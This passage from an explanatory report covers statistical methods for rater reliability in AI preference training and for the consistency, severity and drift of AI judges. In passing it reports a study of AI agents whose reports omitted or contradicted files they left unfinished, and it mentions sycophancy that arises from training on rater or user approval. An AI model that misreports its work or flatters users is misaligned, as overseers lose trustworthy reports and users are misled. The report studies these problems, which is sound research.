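3. It uses those probabilities to update the raters' rates, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
4. It averages each rater's rates of correct votes across the three possible preferences to get a reliability score.
5. It labels each pair with the most probable preference, discards ties, and gives a pair more weight in training when reliable raters agree on it.

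One accurate rater's vote can be stronger evidence than two opposing votes from less accurate raters. If ties are impossible and both answers start out equally likely, a vote from someone who is right 90 per cent of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 for their choice. Two opposing votes from people who are each right 60 per cent of the time give odds of 2.25 to 1 the other way. Together, the three votes still give odds of 4 to 1 for the first rater's choice.

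The weight of a pair in the DPO experiments is

½ × (1 + tanh(1 − H))

where H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. A 3–2 split among equally reliable raters has a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous vote 0.88. A contested pair that survives step 5 therefore still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model and adjusts for length. SimPO is a variant of DPO.

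| Model, method and data | Before training | Standard training | With RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO, MultiPref | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO, MultiPref | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO, MultiPref | 49.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO, HelpSteer2 | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |

Most gains with DPO were modest. On Arena-Hard, a test with harder requests, the Qwen model trained with DPO on MultiPref scored 77.1 per cent with RGPO and 78.2 per cent without it. On HelpSteer2, standard training made the Llama model worse, and training with RGPO left it little better than it was before training.

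Most of the benefit came from the new labels. For the Llama model on MultiPref, relabelling without the training weights gave a win rate of 37.5 per cent, while using the weights without relabelling gave 35.8 per cent. Relabelling also raised the share of ties from 12 to 29 per cent. RGPO discards ties, so some of the gain may come from dropping contested pairs. Removing the pairs that raters felt least confident about raised the win rate only to 36.1 per cent.

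The reliability scores need careful interpretation because the lowest ones in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had rated very few pairs. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the annotation list as a separate rater. Gains on that dataset therefore can't show that the method found reliable people.

Reliability can also vary from answer to answer. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of trusted ratings to estimate two error rates for every answer: μ, the chance that a good answer gets a bad rating, and ν, the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. If r is 1 for a good rating and 0 for a bad one, the corrected rating is

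(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ at 0.3 and ν at 0.1, a good rating becomes 1.5 and a bad one −0.17. The corrected ratings average 1 for answers that are really good and 0 for those that are really bad. The method estimates the error rates by matching corrected ratings with trusted ratings of similar answers.

Pan and colleagues added simulated errors to three datasets and kept 5 per cent of the original labels as trusted ratings. On HelpSteer, the reward model explained 34 per cent of the variation in the original labels when the correction used a separate error rate for each answer, and 10 per cent when it used one rate for all answers. They also trained Qwen3-8B against reward models built from safety data. Its score on HarmBench, a safety test, was 0.79 with the correction and 0.67 without it. With real raters, the result would depend on who supplied the trusted ratings, because their judgement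 would define what counts as an error.

### Whether reliability weights silence minorities

A method that estimates reliability from agreement can rate people as unreliable because their preferences are unusual. Suppose seven of ten raters prefer warm replies and three consistently prefer blunt ones. RGPO would probably treat the majority's preference as correct and the three raters as usually wrong. If the three disagreed with the majority often enough, step 2 would count their votes for blunt replies as evidence in favor of warm ones.

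Huang and colleagues reply that the hidden preference is a statistical summary and is not meant to impose one objectively correct answer. Their weights also reduce the effect of contested pairs on training. This protects a minority only slightly, because training still moves the model towards the majority's preference.

Other ways of handling disagreement don't automatically solve the problem. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared a hate-speech classifier trained on majority labels with one trained on soft labels and one trained on each annotator's labels separately. On disputed posts, about 70 per cent of predictions matched the majority. Modelling annotators separately was least accurate on those posts, but it lowered the classifier's average confidence in its errors on borderline cases from 0.71 to 0.50.

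The objection is much stronger for matters of taste than for facts. A developer could estimate raters' reliability only from checkable items, such as whether a link works, and give raters equal weight on questions of tone. It could also check whether raters with low reliability scores agree with one another, since people who share a minority view will and careless raters usually won't.

### Keeping several acceptable answers

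Some disagreements between raters don't need to be settled by choosing one answer. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia judged whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each of the 107 prompts. If the prompt asked when the country became independent, for example, a person might accept both 1957, when Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 79 per cent of prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so choosing only one would discard an answer that most of that prompt's raters accepted.

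That figure is weaker evidence of shared local perspectives than it seems. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers. If they had accepted that share at random, at least two answers would have had majority support on about 80 per cent of prompts. The study shows that people often accept more than one answer when the format allows it. Chua and colleagues did not train a model, so the effect on an assistant is unknown. A developer could test it by training the reward model to give all accepted answers the same score and rejected answers a lower one.

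### When raters change between training runs

Suppose 55 per cent of raters for one version prefer blunt replies, but only 45 per cent do for the next. The reward gap changes from 0.20 to −0.20. With β at 5 and the same starting model, the share of blunt replies would fall from 73 to 27 per cent. A 10-point difference between the panels would therefore produce a 46-point difference in the assistant's behaviour.

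This difference remains even when one panel scores both versions, because the assistant really has changed. The developer might still credit a new training method for a change caused by rater recruitment.

The same raters could also start to reward different things. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that sustained stress or distressing material could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, and they propose ways to test this. If the shift lasted throughout data collection, averaging their ratings would not remove it, even if the raters worked independently.

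Who writes the prompts may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, because they may hold the mistaken belief that the prompt expresses. If so, a developer that starts training on users' clicks, as OpenAI did for the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, could make its next version more sycophantic even if nobody's preferences have changed.

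A developer could check for such effects before training a new version. It could have the old and new raters label the same few thousand pairs of answers, train a reward model on each set of labels, and count how often the two models rank a pair differently. Some differences would arise by chance, so it should also compare two models trained on labels from separate halves of the old panel. If the models from the old and new panels disagree much more often than those two do, the change of raters is likely to change how the next version behaves.

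## Statistical models that separate raters from the versions they rate

If the same raters score every version on the same prompts, their severity cancels out when the versions are compared. Developers can't always arrange this, because raters leave, versions arrive months apart, and some raters score far more answers than others. Examination boards have the same problem with essay markers. They use one method to adjust scores for each marker's severity and another to plan how many markers and tasks they need.

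### The many-facet Rasch model

The original Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, predicts whether someone will answer a test question correctly from their ability minus the question's difficulty. In 1989 John Michael Linacre extended it to cover raters and other influences on a score, which he called facets. For an assistant's answers, the many-facet version is

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − τₖ

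- Pₖ is the probability that the rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ the probability of the score just below it.
- θ is the quality of the answer.
- α is the rater's severity.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. Raters may give high scores for clarity more readily than for accuracy.
- τₖ is a threshold for moving up to score k. Raters may go from 4 to 5 easily but reserve 7 for exceptional answers.

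The left side is the log-odds, in logits. At 0 the two scores are equally likely, and at 1 the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower one. With a quality of 1.0, a severity of 0.5, a difficulty of 0.2 and a threshold of −0.3, the log-odds are 0.6, so the higher score is 1.8 times as likely.

A computer program finds the values that best explain all the scores together. It can then convert each answer's quality back into a "fair average", the score to expect from a rater of average severity.

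The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes, applies the model to essays from a German-language examination. The 18 raters were all extensively trained, yet their severities spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the range in the candidates' proficiency. Using fair averages changed the final level of 17.3 per cent of candidates. One candidate was scored by the two strictest raters, and adjusting for their severity raised the candidate's average from 4.33 to 4.84, enough for a higher level. Those two raters had agreed well with each other, so their agreement rate did not show that both were strict.

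The model also helps identify erratic raters. A fit statistic compares each rater's scores with the model's predictions and has an expected value of 1. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 1.5 means the rater is too unpredictable. A value below 0.5 means the scores are suspiciously predictable, perhaps because one rater copied another.

### A ranking that reverses after adjustment

Suppose a lenient rater and a strict rater mark answers as acceptable or not. The lenient rater scores mostly version A and the strict rater mostly version B, but both score the same 20 answers from each version. There is one criterion and one threshold, and for simplicity, all answers from a version are equally good.

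| | Version A acceptable | Version B acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 80 of 100 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Strict rater | 8 of 20 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Unadjusted total | 88 of 120 (73%) | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| Estimate for a rater of average severity | 62% | 79% |

Version A leads by 8 percentage points in the unadjusted totals, but both raters passed B more often. The lenient rater's odds of passing an answer were 4 to 1 for A (80 against 20) and 9 to 1 for B. The strict rater's odds were 0.67 to 1 for A and 1.5 to 1 for B. Each rater's odds were 2.25 times as high for B, so B's quality is higher by ln(2.25), or 0.81 logits. For each version, the lenient rater's odds were six times the strict rater's, so the raters differ in severity by ln(6), or 1.79 logits. Real data rarely fit this exactly, and with 50 raters and uneven workloads, nobody could work out these differences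 just by looking at the table.

The adjusted result is still uncertain, largely because the lenient rater saw so few of B's answers. A rough 95 per cent interval for B's advantage runs from −0.02 to 1.64 logits. If each rater had scored 60 answers from each version and passed the same percentages, the interval would have been 0.21 to 1.41. The unadjusted totals would then have been 60 per cent for A and 75 per cent for B, so the developer would have had the right ranking without a statistical model.

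### Why raters must share answers

Suppose each version has its own rater. The lenient rater passes 80 per cent of A's answers and the strict rater passes 60 per cent of B's, a gap of 0.98 logits. Several combinations of rater severity and version quality fit these figures perfectly.

| Explanation | B's quality minus A's | Strict rater's severity minus lenient rater's |
|---|---|---|
| The raters are equally severe | −0.98 | 0 |
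| The versions are equally good | 0 | 0.98 |
| The values from the previous example | 0.81 | 1.79 |

Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for Linacre's program Facets, explains that all the values in one unconnected group can move up or down together without changing how well the model fits. There are therefore infinitely many solutions, and collecting a million more answers in the same way would not help to choose between them. Facets warns the user about this but still prints one of the solutions.

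The page recommends checking for such gaps during scoring, when it is easy to switch some raters between panels. Afterwards, the analyst needs information from elsewhere, which anchor responses can supply if both panels have scored them. Otherwise the analyst can assume either that the two panels are equally severe on average, which is risky when panels are small, or that the two versions are equally good, which defeats the purpose of the comparison.

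Large datasets can also have gaps. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, a study of a British medical examination, found that its full set of 142,030 marks was connected, but that one pair of sittings, analysed alone, split into 19 separate groups. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, adds that linking accuracy depends heavily on how many raters and tasks the groups share. If a developer can get only one rating for most answers, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend having all raters score one common set.

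### Planning a comparison with generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, helps a developer decide how much scoring to do. The developer first runs a pilot study in which several raters score several versions on the same prompts on more than one day. An analyst then estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from versions, prompts, raters and days, and how much from their combinations.

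If every version gets the same prompts, raters and days, differences in how hard the prompts are or how strict the raters are cancel out. The combinations that involve the version do not:

- version and prompt: a version does better on some requests than on others, partly by luck in the answers it happened to write;
- version and rater: a rater likes one version's style throughout;
- version and day: the whole panel favours one version more on some days than on others;
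- the remainder, such as a lapse of attention on one answer.

The variance of the difference between two versions' average scores is then

2 × (V₁/prompts + V₂/raters + V₃/days + V₄/ratings)

where V₁ to V₄ are the variances of the four combinations in the order listed, and "ratings" is the number of scores per version. Suppose a pilot on a seven-point scale gives 1, 0.04, 0.005 and 1, and that the versions' true quality has a variance of 0.03. The table forecasts the results if one rater scores both versions' answers to each prompt.

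| Raters | Prompts | Days | 95% margin for the difference | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | ±0.34 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 1 | ±0.32 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1 | ±0.25 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 5 | ±0.18 | 0.88 |

Reliability here is the share of the variance in versions' average scores that comes from real differences between them. Quadrupling the number of prompts barely improves the forecast, because the result still depends largely on the tastes of five people. Dividing the original 1,000 prompts among 40 raters over five days roughly halves the margin without extra ratings.

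A comparison with a fixed pass mark needs more raters, because their severity no longer cancels out. If severity has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, 40 raters add 0.36/40, or 0.009, to each version's error variance, which was only 0.004 in the last design.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 AI judges each read 977 practice essays for a Brazilian examination and scored every essay three times. The estimated variances imply a reliability of 0.72 for ranking essays on the same topic when one judge reads each essay once. Three readings by that judge would raise it to 0.77, while one reading by each of three judges would raise it to 0.88.

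The accuracy of these forecasts depends on the pilot. In Kishore's simulated data, three AI models scored the same texts, and the estimated variance in their severity was 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A pilot with three raters or two days would give similarly imprecise estimates of the differences between raters or days.

### Correcting the ratings of OpenAI's summaries

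In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the Rasch model to ratings from the summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale of 1 to 7. The 6,312 ratings covered 19 sources of summaries: 17 model set-ups, human writers, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

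Agreement between raters of the same summary was modest, partly because most raters gave so many 7s. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict. Rater 10, one of the strict ones, also tended to stay in the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a model with separate thresholds for each rater to capture these habits.

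T5, which was trained on human-written news summaries, had the highest raw average. Another model trained on such summaries came second, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models, including T5, and above the human-written summaries. A developer using the raw scores would have chosen a different training method from one using the adjusted scores.

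There are good reasons to doubt the new ranking, though. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so differences in severity should already have mostly cancelled out in the raw averages. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the model separately for each source, because they could not estimate a joint model with source as a facet from the data. Each fit has its own zero point, and the paper describes no step that puts the 19 fits on a common scale. Many summaries had only one rater, so a rater who happened to receive weak summaries from a source could look severe.

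Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their work a proof of concept. It shows that the model can pick out unusual raters such as Rater 10, but it is weak evidence that the original ranking was wrong. A stronger test would estimate one severity for each rater from all 19 sources and check whether the new ranking holds. Zhang and Esposito's study of job-interview recordings is more convincing because the first reviewer's scores also rose when taken alone.

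Adjustments can also reorder a ranking by chance. *LLM Judges as Raters* ranked the 12 AI judges by their agreement with human scores, before and after correcting for severity. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 in weighted kappa. Reassigning the corrections at random showed that a reversal would have to exceed 0.107 to rule out chance, so all sixteen could be due to chance.

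### Rasch comparisons of human and AI raters

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used the model to compare nine AI models with 11,143 people who had rated hateful comments on social media. The people had answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. On 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings, all nine AI models rated the comments as more hateful than the median person would.

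Each model's severity varied between questions. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the ratings differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The AI models applied the general label "hate speech" especially readily, but were mostly more reluctant than expected to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Subtracting one number from all of a model's scores would therefore leave errors in opposite directions on different questions.

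Reversing the order of the questions made most models less likely to rate content as hateful, significantly so for four of them. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring categories fell by nearly half. A developer who reordered a rubric between two review rounds could mistake this kind of shift for a change in the assistant.

Sachdeva and Boudol also found that raters can agree even when a scale works badly. The AI models agreed well on the question about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. But the thresholds between its five response categories were out of order, so a higher category did not reliably require a more violent comment. Merging some categories might fix this. The study covers hate speech, not assistants' answers, and the models rated each comment only once.

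*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people and AI judges have trouble with the same cases. The researchers analysed 1,600 news summaries that eight people and 17 small open models had scored on four criteria. They fitted separate Rasch models to the human and AI scores, then measured how far the actual scores for each summary and criterion were from the predicted ones. A large average gap means that raters scored that summary inconsistently on that criterion, even after the Rasch model adjusted for rater severity and summary quality.

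Human and AI estimates of summary quality had a correlation of 0.37, or 0.69 when the comparison was limited to the three human experts and the seven largest models. In both comparisons, people and AI judges barely agreed on which cases were hard to score, with a correlation of 0.09. AI judges were relatively erratic when checking whether a summary matched its source, with 75 per cent of those cases counted as hard for them and 51 per cent for people. On coherence, 35 per cent of cases counted as hard for AI judges and 57 per cent for people.

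Sending a case to people whenever AI judges disagree could therefore work well for factual checks, since people often find those cases easier, but it would miss many coherence cases that divide people. The correlation of 0.09 probably understates the overlap, because a gap based on eight people's scores is a noisy measure of difficulty. Comparing two halves of the human panel would show how high the correlation could be.

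### Estimating errors when nobody knows the right answer

The Rasch model suits graded scores. For categories such as "violation" and "no violation", Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates each rater's error rates without using any correct answers. It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, then alternates between estimating error rates and improving the labels, as the reliability weighting of Huang and colleagues does.

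Suppose the method estimates that 10 per cent of answers break a rule, and that two raters each catch 80 per cent of violations and wrongly mark 5 per cent of acceptable answers. If only one of them marks an answer, the odds that it is a violation are

(0.10 × 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.37

or a probability of 27 per cent. If both mark it, the probability is 97 per cent. A majority vote could not settle the first case at all. According to *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024), models of this kind outperform majority voting in producing labels for training.

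The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. It must also assume that raters are mostly better than chance, because swapping all the labels and error rates would fit the data equally well.

### What these models cannot correct

The standard Rasch model gives each rater one severity for the whole dataset. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, points out that this assumption often fails when people rate for several hours or days. Uto's model estimates a new severity for each period based on the rater's previous one, so it can track a rater who gradually becomes stricter. But if a panel scores only version A in March and only version B in June, the model can't distinguish a stricter panel from a worse version unless the panel also scores the same anchor responses in both rounds.

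Severity may also depend on the quality of the answer. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested 11 AI judges on four sets of English essays. In two of the sets, all 11 were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to human raters. A single severity correction for each judge would then overcorrect some essays and undercorrect others.

The standard model also assumes that an answer has one underlying quality. Suppose half the raters give the warm reply to the café owner a 6 and the blunt reply a 3, while the other half do the opposite. The model would estimate that the replies are equally good and the raters equally severe, and their disagreement would show up only as poor model fit. Some models have several dimensions, but as the Council of Europe guide notes, someone must then decide how far strength on one dimension makes up for weakness on another.

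Ratings must also be independent once the model has allowed for quality, severity and difficulty. *Violation of conditional independence in the many-facets Rasch model* (2021) lists several raters scoring the same work as one situation that can break this rule. If an invented source fools three raters, the model counts their high scores as three separate pieces of evidence. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader concern about item response theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's. Researchers developed its standard estimation methods for human test results, and data from AI benchmarks often differ from those results.

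Neither the Rasch model nor Dawid and Skene's method can distinguish a biased majority from a correct one, and this is their most serious limit. If 14 of 15 raters enjoy flattery, the Rasch model will estimate a high quality for flattering answers, and the fifteenth rater will appear severe or erratic. Dawid and Skene's method will estimate a high error rate for that rater.

When a whole group of raters may be too harsh or lenient, the Council of Europe guide suggests comparing their ratings with benchmark ratings from outside the group. Among the café replies, a developer could include some with factual errors that staff have already confirmed, and check whether the panel marks them down. This works only for faults that staff can check, not for tone.

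## Whether AI judges are more consistent than people

Fatigue doesn't affect a judge model's scores, and the model stays available, so a developer can use it to score every version again in an afternoon. Judge models now do much of the scoring that human raters once did, including most of Anthropic's behavioural audit. Their scores usually vary less from day to day (D) than people's do. But judge models still differ in severity (S) and in how they react to particular answers (P). Replacing a judge with a newer release can also shift every score at once, like a change of review round (R).

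### How often a judge repeats itself

AI judges can be very consistent when the question is concrete. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 774 runs in which an AI agent had not covered all its assigned files, and judged whether the agent's report disclosed this, omitted it or claimed the opposite. Over eight attempts, the judge gave the same verdict every time for 91.1 per cent of runs, and individual verdicts matched the most common verdict for the run 97.7 per cent of the time. In the memory study, people comparing two answers repeated their preference after three days only 68 per cent of the time, though a preference is also less clear-cut than an omission.

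Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, found a less stable case while developing a Tamil chat model. They had the judge Kimi K3 mark the same 100 replies as usable or not four times at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output. It judged 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable.

Thirteen verdicts changed between the first pass and the second, all on borderline replies. The number of replies judged usable fell by 11, so twelve verdicts must have changed from usable to unusable and one the other way. If borderline verdicts changed independently, a split that uneven would occur about one time in 300. The judge may have been stricter throughout the second pass, as a human rater can be on a bad day, although, of the four passes, these two also had the most different totals. Kumaresan and colleagues now average several passes and treat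 differences of a few points on 100 replies as inconclusive.

Repeating the same request can also make a judge look more consistent than it is, because the presentation never changes. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four older families of open models compare pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed the result in 55.4 per cent of cases. Random choices would have changed it about half the time, so the judges were often following position instead of content. Averaging the two orders removes this effect, but it turns every reversed pair into a tie and discards any real preference in those pairs.

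A judge can also be consistently wrong. In Tiwari's experiment, two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same score on all three attempts for 97.3 and 92.3 per cent of answers, respectively. But their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average score from nine people, and they overrated the answers by about 23 and 10 points out of 100. Stronger judges should do better, but high agreement between a judge's repeated scores is not evidence that they do.

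### Differences in severity between judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* is a pre-registered audit, meaning its author fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. Its twelve judges scored Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human reference, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points.

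The usual check on a judge, correlation with human scores, would not detect this gap because it ignores a constant difference in severity. All twelve judges' scores had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. A developer could choose between two judges with nearly equal correlations and get very different pass rates.

On four sets of English essays, the average scores of the strictest and most lenient of eleven AI judges differed by 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, while those of two trained people differed by about 1 per cent. Comparing the extremes of a larger group with a single pair exaggerates the contrast, but on a matched measure the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's. Less closely trained people can differ far more than this pair did, as the four raters in the product-design experiment showed, so AI judges may be no further apart than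 an ordinary review panel.

Nine of the twelve AI judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single reading of the essays, and the other three needed two. Yet on three of the four English sets, even the best judge's scores were further from the human scores than the two trained raters' scores were from each other. Having a judge read the essays again did little to reduce this difference, because further readings only give a more precise estimate of the score that judge gives on average.

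### What happens when the judge is updated

The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same Brazilian essays. In all five, the two judges differed in severity by more than chance could explain.

| Change of judge | Average change in score (out of 1,000) | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
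| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | No clear change |

Scores shifted in opposite directions with the two later Sonnet releases, so a developer can't predict the next shift from the last one. If a developer had scored one model version with Sonnet 4.5 and an equally good one with Sonnet 4.6, the second would have seemed much worse.

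The prediction was "silent drift", in which a judge's severity changes while its agreement with people stays the same. The test found no such case. Scores did shift, but agreement changed too in four of the five comparisons, and the fifth was inconclusive. A developer tracking only agreement would therefore have had some warning, but would not have known which way the scores had moved or by how much.

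Scoring the same 20 essays with both judges, as anchor responses, would have detected four of the five changes at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point change in Opus, would have taken about 100 essays. In a simulation, calibrating each release against 100 human-scored essays reduced the false 133-point decline to almost zero on average, with a typical error of 6.6 points. This calibration corrects for a judge's general severity, but its scores for particular essays can still differ from those people give.

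A developer may not be able to avoid these shifts by keeping an old judge. During the audit, the provider ended access to Sonnet 4, so that judge never scored the English essays. An open model that the developer runs on its own computers doesn't carry this risk.

The sizes of these effects probably don't apply to scoring assistants. Even on the same Brazilian essays, replacing five separate marks with one overall mark moved some judges' severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the English rubric changed which judges were strictest. The judges also had to score without first writing out their reasoning, and the human reference scores for the Brazilian essays came from correction websites whose raters are unknown. The audit's general warning about severity probably does apply, because judges also differ in severity when scoring assistants' behaviour. In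 *PowerBench* (2026), a study of requests that would shift power between people or groups, one judge counted refusals in 16.0 per cent of a set of English answers and another in 12.0 per cent of the same set.

### One rule at a time or the whole rulebook

AI judges can also contradict themselves when the number of rules they are given changes. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The assistant replies that it is generally considered safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the reply against only one rule, on regulated advice, but found none when it checked the reply against that rule and 56 others together.

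The researchers call it multi-rule inconsistency when a judge finds that a conversation breaks a rule checked separately but not the rulebook as a whole. They assume that breaking any rule breaks the rulebook. They tested six judges on 500 conversations, using a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec with 57 rules. With two rules, the judges contradicted themselves in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations. With all 57, they did so in 40 to 80 per cent.

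When the judges had to list a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the list, so they were not simply failing to add up their own findings. But the listed verdicts differed from those the same judges gave when they saw each rule alone. Depending on the judge, verdicts differed significantly on 65 to 79 per cent of rules, and the listed verdicts were nearly always the more lenient. The largest changes often involved rules of style, such as being concise or warm, but some rules on preventing harm and staying within authorised limits were affected too.

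Part of the increase as rules are added may come from mistakes accumulating across separate checks. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1 per cent of single-rule checks, at least one of 57 independent checks would raise a false alarm in 44 per cent of conversations. This can't explain the rates with two rules, or why individual rules received more lenient verdicts. The study has no correct answers against which to compare the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the separate checks or the full rulebook gave better ones. It also has no human raters, who might well behave the same way.

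Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- Forcing the judge to go through every rule made three judges more consistent and two less.
- Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to match its own separate verdicts reduced its inconsistency from 70.9 to 37.5 per cent. The training mostly changed its verdicts on the whole rulebook and left those on single rules alone.
- Rewriting the rules with an AI system made 17.8 per cent of conversations consistent under one new rulebook and 21.4 per cent under another, while making about 4 per cent inconsistent. Both rulebooks stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply.

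Adding rules between review rounds is the immediate danger for a developer comparing versions, because the judge could become more lenient on the old rules and the new version would then seem to break them less often. Rescoring both versions with the same rulebook avoids this.

### Where judges disagree about the rules

AI judges from different developers agree on behaviour rules about as often as people agree on preference pairs. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judges the complete Model Spec and 5,000 answers from OpenAI models. Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48.1 per cent of the answers as violations or unclear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3 35.5 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 per cent of answers, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters,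 was 0.42.

Some of this disagreement comes from unclear rules. In one case, an assistant gave a user the home-school science curriculum they wanted, without evolution or climate change. The o3 judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude judged it inaccurate because it left out established science. The Model Spec requires factual accuracy but, on the researchers' reading, doesn't settle whether a deliberate omission breaks that rule. In another case, o3 judged that an explanation of how banks assess loans needed a disclaimer, while Claude considered the explanation educational.

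The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from different interpretations rather than mistakes, and that developers can use them to find rules that need examples or clearer definitions. That use is sensible, though the published examples can't show how common each cause is. The researchers also designed the requests to force a choice between two values, so judges would probably agree more on ordinary conversations.

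How the developer combines AI judges' verdicts matters as much as it does with people's. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models behaved most differently, all five models failed 9.7 per cent of the time when a majority of judges decided, and 49.4 per cent of the time when one judge's objection was enough.

Judges agree more when answers are easier to check. In *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, the average kappa among five judges was 0.868 for quantitative questions and 0.682 for one of the more subjective categories.

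### When a judge may replace people

A developer needs some way to decide whether a judge is good enough, and a fixed agreement rate is a poor one when people disagree with each other. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual raters instead. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples, and the judge labels them too. The test then works as follows:

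1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each example, see whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the judge does at least as well as the rater, after an allowance for being cheaper and faster.
4. Repeat this for every rater. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose an AI judge and a human rater are compared on 100 café replies by how closely each agrees with the other raters. The judge is at least as close as the human on 80 replies, and the human is at least as close as the judge on 85. With an allowance of 15 percentage points, the judge's 80% must exceed 70% (85% minus 15 points) by more than chance would explain. The judge can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than the person it replaces.

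Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. That is encouraging, but a developer would have to test the particular judge and prompt it planned to use, because trying many combinations makes it more likely that at least one will pass.

The human labels determine what counts as success. If the raters all enjoy flattery, a judge that favors it too will pass easily, and a better judge may fail. If the raters agree very little, the judge only has to match the group as closely as one unreliable person does. A pass also applies only to the judge and the kind of answers tested, so a developer should repeat the test when it updates the judge or when a new model version behaves very differently from earlier ones. The developer can therefore employ fewer raters, but it still needs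 some.

### Judges that resemble the model they score

A judge from the same family as the model it scores could favour that model's answers or miss faults that the two share. Anthropic's use of Mythos 5 to judge both itself and its successor raises both possibilities.

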